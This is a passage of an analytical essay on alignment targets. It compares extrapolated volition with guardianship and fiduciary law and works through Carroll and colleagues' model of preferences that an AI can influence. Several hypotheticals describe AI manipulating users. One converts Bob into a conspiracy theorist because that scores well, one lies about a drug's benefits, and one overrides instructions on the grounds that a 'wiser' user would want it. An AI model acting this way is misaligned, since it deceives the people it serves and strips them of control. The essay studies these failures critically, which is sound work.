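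A second objection is that other people will not wait for the child to grow up. They will build factories and armies and claim resources, and unless everyone agrees to hold back, the child will inherit only what the parent has fought for. The AI would therefore have to acquire a great deal of power on people's behalf and give it to them later, when they might have no means of making it do so.

The law on children also supports a different conclusion than the argument needs. Courts generally decide for young children by asking what is best for them, without trying to reconstruct what they would choose as adults. If we were like children to an AI, the nearest legal standard would be best interests, and our idealized preferences would matter only as part of what is good for us.

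The analogy leaves out judicial review, which protects wards. Irene's son would answer to a judge who can understand his reasons as well as he does. If an AI were as far above all of us as adults are above children, no human judge could review its decisions in that way. People are therefore less able to supervise an AI the more closely they resemble its wards.

### The council for ant preferences

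The gap in ability between an AI and the people it serves could be much wider than the gap between adults and children. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines the memoirs of humans whom ants have got to serve them. Some spear anteaters but never study disease, so a plague wipes out colonies. Others are allowed only to give the ants information, but they cannot explain infection to an ant. Another group is allowed to take only actions that ants would recognize, such as steering an infected ant away from the nest. These humans understand the fungus that is killing the ants but are not allowed to use an antifungal.

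The last memoir comes closest to extrapolated volition. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that they would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Some members disagree with this conclusion, which nobody can check by asking the ants.

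Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that understood relativity would have to be a very different creature. The council might give up and maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but he objects that this would reflect the council's view of what is good for ants more than anything the ants want. Gutheil and Appelbaum's phrase "best interests in disguise" would also fit the council, although Conitzer does not make that connection.

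Conitzer discusses several limits of the analogy. Humans and ants both evolved, whereas people would design the AI. The AI might also be only somewhat more intelligent than we are, in which case we could, with effort and help, still understand its decisions well enough to contribute. Conitzer finds this hard to believe, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. He takes more seriously the possibility of an AI that far outstrips us in some abilities but not in others.

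People can also state wishes about things they do not understand. Yudkowsky's Fred has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system, but he would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips. He can say that he wants his children to live and doesn't want anyone to deceive him. An ant can't give the council instructions like these. Fred's instructions leave many questions open, but they give his wishes more influence over an unfamiliar decision than an ant's wishes could have.

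If the ant analogy holds, an AI has a reason to decide for us, but there is much less reason to call its decisions ours. A less capable AI would know what our preferences meant, but we could often understand its choices too, so it should ask us.

### Duties to a client who can decide

The law has other models for acting on behalf of people who can decide for themselves. A client hires a lawyer because the lawyer knows more, but the client still makes the decisions about her own life. The lawyer is a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty of loyalty and care to the person they act for.

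Benthall and Shekman (2023) give two reasons why the law imposes fiduciary duties in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*. First, the client is vulnerable because she has entrusted her money, body or secrets to someone with more knowledge or power. Second, no contract can cover everything an expert might have to do, so a duty of loyalty and care fills the gaps, and a court can review the expert's conduct afterward.

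On the second account, fiduciary duties are the terms both sides would have agreed to if they could have negotiated every detail, so fiduciary law also relies on a hypothetical choice. But the client actually hired the lawyer, and the hypothetical terms fill gaps in that agreement. A surrogate can have authority without one, and so could an AI that extrapolated everyone's volition.

Benthall and Shekman advise designers to identify the setting, decide whom the system serves, and assess those people's best interests before making the system loyal to them. The assessment could bring back every dispute about best interests. An investment fiduciary can follow well-established standards of financial prudence, but an assistant that discusses marriage, illness and religion has no comparable standard.

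Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes extending fiduciary duties to conversational AI, which currently owes its users none. A chatbot would have to disclose conflicts of interest, protect private information and stop prolonging conversations when that harmed the user. For example, if a company had taken money from payday lenders, its chatbot would have to disclose this to a user who asked about small-business loans. The law could place the duties on the company, which answers the objection that a tool cannot owe anyone loyalty.

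Erickson recognizes that such a chatbot could become overbearing. He would have it refuse to help with self-harm, but still tell an adult about vaping and warn her of the risks. He would base the decision on how severe, likely and immediate the harm is, and on whether it affects anyone else. This approach is much closer than extrapolated volition to how doctors treat capable patients.

But fiduciary duties do not rule out surrogate decisions, since guardians are fiduciaries too. An AI that is a fiduciary should serve the user and not its maker, but this leaves open whether it should follow her instructions or act for her good. Court review would also come too late if the AI had done something irreversible.

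### Agreed rules for an assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI should meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. People build their preferences out of reasons and values, some of which they may be unable to rank, and their preferences change over time and conflict from one setting to another. In their view, everyone with a stake in the standards should help negotiate them, and different AI systems would follow different rules.

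Suppose a man tells a medical assistant to cancel his scan. The agreed rules might require it to explain the risk once, offer another date and then cancel. An AI acting on his idealized preferences might keep the appointment because he would want the scan if he thought about it longer. Under the agreed rules, he knows in advance what the assistant will do and can complain if it does something else.

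The surrogate standards are also rules for a role, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't make this comparison. A daughter deciding for her father follows rules that legislators and judges wrote in public and that patients' groups can try to change. Her authority comes from those rules, which specify when she should make the choice he would have made. Guardianship law is therefore a more direct precedent for giving AI publicly agreed roles than for giving it a general power to act on idealized preferences.

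Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give a further reason to prefer agreed rules. They reject the view, for which they cite Yudkowsky, that society has a hidden common goal that everyone's "better self" would endorse. They think societies work because people who disagree have ways of settling conflicts, and they suspect that a search for deeper agreement may end with one group imposing its values on the others.

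However, Kazeev and Phan (2026) warn in *Position* that a procedure for negotiating rules may endorse harmful values if the negotiators hold them. The history of guardianship supports this warning, since few "fools" can have had any say in the rule that gave the Crown the profits from their estates. The proposal depends heavily on who takes part, and some of the people most affected may need support to participate.

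### Idealized targets in 2026

Kazeev and Phan defend a limited kind of idealized target, in which AI puts people's aspirations ahead of their immediate reactions. People say they want honest answers, for example, but tend to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. Kazeev and Phan would train AI to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let people's differing values decide the many legitimate trade-offs that remain. They reject extrapolated volition as the test of what those limits should be.

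Developers could check much of this without simulating a wiser version of anybody, by comparing an AI's forecasts with what happens or its medical advice with how patients do. However, the target leaves many personal decisions open. An accurate, honest and lawful AI could tell Ray's wife what dialysis will do to him, but she would still have to decide whether he should have it.

Without a rule about honesty, an AI that serves idealized preferences could excuse deceiving people now by predicting that they would approve on reflection. An AI that cared only about results might find that exaggerating a drug's benefits makes patients more likely to take it, and some of those patients might be grateful if they later learned why it had lied. Kazeev and Phan's rule would still forbid the lie and allow the AI only the choices of emphasis and timing open to an honest clinician.

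In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues want AI to help people flourish but reject any single ideal of the good life. Unlike Yudkowsky, they do not look for values on which people would converge. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes an AI to help her act in line with her deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals.

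An assistant that observed this distinction would serve the man with the resignation letter better. On a calm day, he could tell it to hold any angry message to his boss until the next morning. When it holds his letter, it follows an instruction he actually gave, much as Nina's doctors would follow her directive during a manic episode. The delay is short, and he can still resign in the morning.

If he instead told the assistant to do whatever he would want if he were wiser, he would give it far more power. Nina named the behavior that should trigger her treatment, and she can revise her directive after each episode. His instruction would include nothing that specific, and the assistant could treat any later attempt to cancel it as something a wiser man would not do.

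## When an AI can change the preferences it serves

Dementia changed what Margo cared about, and the people who later had to decide for her had not caused that change. An AI assistant that someone talks to every day can change some of what that person wants and then satisfy the new wishes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. This is a milder version of the conflict between the two Margos. But suppose developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is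 truly satisfied, though the Alice who set up the assistant might have been horrified.

Software already has some influence of this kind. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what an algorithm showed people shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarized and reported greater well-being. Neither result shows that an assistant can replace someone's values. Changes in expressed emotion can be brief, and people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts, so the effects of leaving can't all be attributed to the algorithm. But the experiments do make it risky to assume that people's preferences stay fixed while software tries to satisfy them.

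### A reward function that can change

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions the AI can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what the person wants and never changes.

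Carroll and colleagues let it change. They add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so two versions of the same person can score the same event differently. The transition function becomes

*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*),

which is the probability that the world will next be in state *s*′ and the person in cognitive state θ′, given the present ones and the AI's action *a*. What the AI does today can therefore affect how the person will score its actions tomorrow.

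Sometimes one policy is best according to every version of the person. Otherwise, someone has to decide which version's evaluation counts. Treating θ as one more fact about the world and writing a single reward function that takes it into account doesn't avoid this decision, because the function still needs a rule for whose evaluation to use at each step. The obvious rule is to use the evaluation of the person as they are at that step, but that is one of the answers in dispute.

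### Ten days with Bob

In one of the team's examples, an AI can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. If it exposes him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then leaves him alone, he goes back to normal. Both versions of Bob have firm views about what the AI should do, whichever version he happens to be at the time:

| | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
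|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI acts once a day for ten days and Bob starts out ordinary. If it always leaves him alone, he stays ordinary and the total is 100, whether we ask him at the start, at the end or along the way.

If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories every day, the total depends on which version of Bob scores the days. Ordinary Bob scores the ten days at −1,000, while Bob as he is at the end scores them at 1,000. If each day's Bob scores his own day, the first day counts −100 and the other nine count 100 each, for a total of 800.

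Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table applies them to Bob's ten days.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person miserable |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
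| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | Converts him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Natural shifts | Whoever the person would have been at each moment without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still allow bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how she changes | Leaves him alone | Often permits almost nothing |
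| Myopic | The present person, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Misses delayed harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | One version, which the designer picks | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD limits the AI to policies that are "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name), meaning that every version of the person likes them at least as much as having the AI do nothing. From these, the AI picks one that it cannot improve for any version without making it worse for another. Ordinary Bob would veto any exposure to conspiracy theories, so only inaction is left.

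Under five of the eight objectives, the AI leaves Bob alone. The simplest of these uses his initial preferences, but it gives a bad result for Derek, a character the team adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. If his AI encouraged him, he would become one and hate it. An AI that scores everything by his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he was. An AI with the natural shifts objective would do the same, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone. Derek avoids this outcome under the real-time objective, which led the AI to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

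An AI that keeps serving a person's initial preferences can also trap him in them. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learned what he wanted, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would pull him back if he started to lose interest. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought might encourage those patterns long after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

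These examples are tiny and invented, and they assume that the AI knows exactly how each person's preferences would change. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Still, some existing methods are fairly close to the objectives that convert Bob. A recommender system that maximizes clicks over a long period is maximizing something like real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of answers they have already read. This resembles final reward, because the answer may have flattered or misled the reader into rating it highly.

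Making an AI plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives. Under the real-time objective, converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone only if the AI plans at least three days ahead. Over two days, converting him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. But clickbait earns its reward immediately, and the user stops trusting the recommendations only later, so an AI that looked further ahead would avoid it.

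### The same numbers for Diana

A defender of the real-time objective could accept the result for Bob. If the numbers are right, he gains far more as a conspiracy theorist than he loses on the first day, and perhaps this looks bad only because we dislike conspiracy theories. But this defense requires scoring both versions of Bob on a common scale, which is hard to justify. It also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. Ordinary Bob could score exposure at −10,000 to stop the other Bob from outvoting him, and the other Bob could exaggerate his own scores in response.

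A deeper difficulty is that two cases can have the same scores but seem to call for different actions. Suppose Diana is lying tired on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These scores are identical to Bob's, so any objective that depends only on the scores must either nudge Diana and convert Bob, or do neither. Many people would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana, at least if she had signed up for it, but would still want the AI to leave Bob alone.

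One objection is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly good for people. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that anyone could write down everything relevant for an AI that works in many areas of life. They seem right, but a designer can improve on the bare numbers without writing down everything. For example, a rule against misleading people would separate many cases like Bob's from many like Diana's.

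### How far the objectives match the views on Margo

The privileged objective fits Dworkin's position better than the initial reward objective does, with the last competent self as the privileged version. Like the initial reward objective, he would judge Margo's last years by what she valued before them, but he would do so because the later Margo could no longer judge her life as a whole, not because her earlier values came first. He would let a Jehovah's Witness in his right mind withdraw a refusal of blood. Presumably he would also let Alice give up her diet if she still had capacity.

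Real-time reward is close to Dresser's view because it counts the interests someone has now. The similarity holds as long as an illness changes those interests and the surrogate responds, but not when the surrogate can change them. Dresser wanted surrogates to serve the patient as she is now, but that doesn't imply that they may change her to make her easier to serve.

The myopic objective is closest to Shiffrin's view, since it is based on what the person wants at the moment. But Shiffrin values people's control over what happens to them, and in this model the person never chooses anything and only scores what the AI does. An AI that correctly guessed where the old man wanted to sit, and wheeled him there without asking, would get the highest score.

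Carter's test also fits the privileged objective, because it counts only the preferences of an imagined, reflective version of the present Margo. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition the same way. Their analysis mostly covers cognitive states that a person could actually reach, which may not include an idealized self. Even when designers pick a suitable version of a person, an AI that serves that version can move the actual person further from it, as happened to Derek.

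Nobody in the debate about Margo defends anything like final reward, which would use her preferences during dementia to evaluate the decades before it.

The outcome under ParetoUD depends on what counts as doing nothing, which neither Margo chose, even though the rule looks like a fair compromise because either of them can veto a change. If doing nothing means giving no antibiotics, the earlier Margo vetoes treatment and the present one dies. If it means letting the nursing home continue its usual care, and that includes treating pneumonia, the present Margo vetoes any interference and lives.

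Jaworska's view is the hardest to place. She would follow what a patient with dementia still values, but not everything the patient merely wants. The cognitive state θ doesn't distinguish the two, because it represents both convictions and cravings only as scores.

### Life plans and passing wants

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) use *v* for how well different ways of living fulfill a person's informed and considered life plan, and *u* for any other preference she might act on. They do not require *v* to be a single number, because someone may be unable to trade her family against her work. Picking a pencil on a whim does her no harm, but if she makes a momentous choice on a whim that conflicts with her life plan, they call it a breakdown in her agency.

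The distinction lets them say when someone may interfere with a competent adult for her own good. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Goldman, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown, but is so absorbed in the conversation that she steps onto a downtown train. The other pulls her off by the hand. London and Heidari think this is justified because it meets four conditions:

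- he knows what she would choose if she were well informed and had considered it in the light of her own goals;
- she is unaware of a fact that would change her choice;
- there is no time to tell her;
- the interference burdens her no more than the risk it averts.

If he had stopped the whole train, or injured her, he would have failed the last condition.

London and Heidari take substituted judgment to confirm that we should help people by reference to their own goals and values. The standard does support that, but surrogates act for people who cannot decide for themselves. The friend on the platform is justified because she will agree with him as soon as he has time to explain, which is seldom true of disputes about how to live.

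They are themselves wary of AI that interferes. Such AI will often misjudge a person's life plan, and so will the people who install it. Suppose Irene's son installs a system in her house that reports her movements to him, because he cares most about her safety. If she cares more about her privacy, the system serves his idea of what is good for her.

### Binding yourself through an assistant

London and Heidari are more comfortable when people restrict themselves. Suppose a man knows that when drunk he sends messages he would never send sober. Before going out, he installs software that blocks them. Existing programs of this kind may make him solve simple math problems before he can send a message. Similarly, an older woman who worries about falling for a scam could have an AI cut off suspicious calls, or stop her from buying gift cards after one.

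This is acceptable because the man sets up the restriction himself, it targets specific behavior he can foresee, and it is limited in duration and extent.

Each of these limits has a purpose. He set up the block himself, so it carries his authority rather than his wife's or the software company's. He foresaw the messages, so his pleas at midnight should count for no more than Nina's do when she is manic. The block ends by morning, so he can reconsider when sober, and meanwhile he can still call a taxi. The last two limits also limit the harm from mistakes. A math test will block some sober people who are bad at arithmetic and let through some drunk people who are good at it, but a wrongly blocked message usually does no worse than arrive late.

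Alice's instruction about food is less satisfactory. She gave it herself and foresaw what she would ask for, but she set no end date. A month later she may just be hungry, or she may have decided she would rather enjoy her meals than live a little longer, and the assistant would have to refuse her either way. She could instead have told it to wait an hour before ordering, or to let the instruction lapse after three months unless she renewed it.

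London and Heidari treat a person's life plan as fixed and leave changes in it to later work. Their account therefore handles the drunk man well, since he will have the same plan in the morning, but it doesn't cover Bob, whose plan has changed. Bob could have told the AI never to show him conspiracy theories. If he calmly asks for them a year later, what changed his mind seems to matter a good deal. If the AI did it against his instructions, it should not be able to use his new preference as permission. If a book or a friend did it, holding him to the old instruction starts to look like the lock-in that comes from relying on initial preferences. But after a year of talking to an assistant and a friend and reading a few books, nobody may be able to tell which of them changed his mind.

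### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment*, from 2026, starts from the view that AI will influence people's preferences whatever anyone does, so the task is to govern the influence. It criticizes ParetoUD as so cautious that in practice it would probably often recommend inaction. In its place, it proposes that an AI should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints:

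- **Inner coherence:** the AI should not set her short-term wants and long-term values too much at odds.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate.
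- **Empowerment:** the less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence has the most exact definition. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance between the preferences we expect her to have at time *t* with the AI and those we would expect under some baseline. Bounded influence sets one fixed limit on Δ(*t*) at any time and another on the sum of Δ(*t*) over all times.

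On its own, this constraint does not distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since the AI might change both people's preferences equally. Epistemic integrity does, because conspiracy theories would give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. Reflective endorsement protects Bob much less. Like final reward, it relies on the preferences he has at the end, and by then he is delighted with the outcome. Even epistemic integrity may not help Alice. An assistant could calm her every evening with true statements, such as that one burger will do her little harm. Only the budget for influence might prevent this, and the proposal does not specify how large that budget should be.

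The proposal also leaves open which baseline an AI's influence should be compared with. For a tutoring program, the fair comparison might be with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about. For someone with an addiction, a baseline of no intervention would protect the addiction, and *Constructive Alignment* concedes that intervention may then be needed to preserve the person's agency. But the proposal does not yet specify who decides that the person's existing preferences are the harmful ones. Guardianship law has courts and a test of capacity for questions like this, though they are imperfect.

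*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a whole population. It raises the concern that a personalized assistant, because it aims at the preferences it currently infers, may fail to keep up as the user or her society changes. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the pattern of people's social connections and how much people differ. At this scale, lock-in could do harm that no individual user would notice. Joseph Saikewicz spent more than 50 years in state institutions, when many families accepted that people like him belonged there. Assistants that had learned those families' wishes and kept serving them might have delayed any change in that view.
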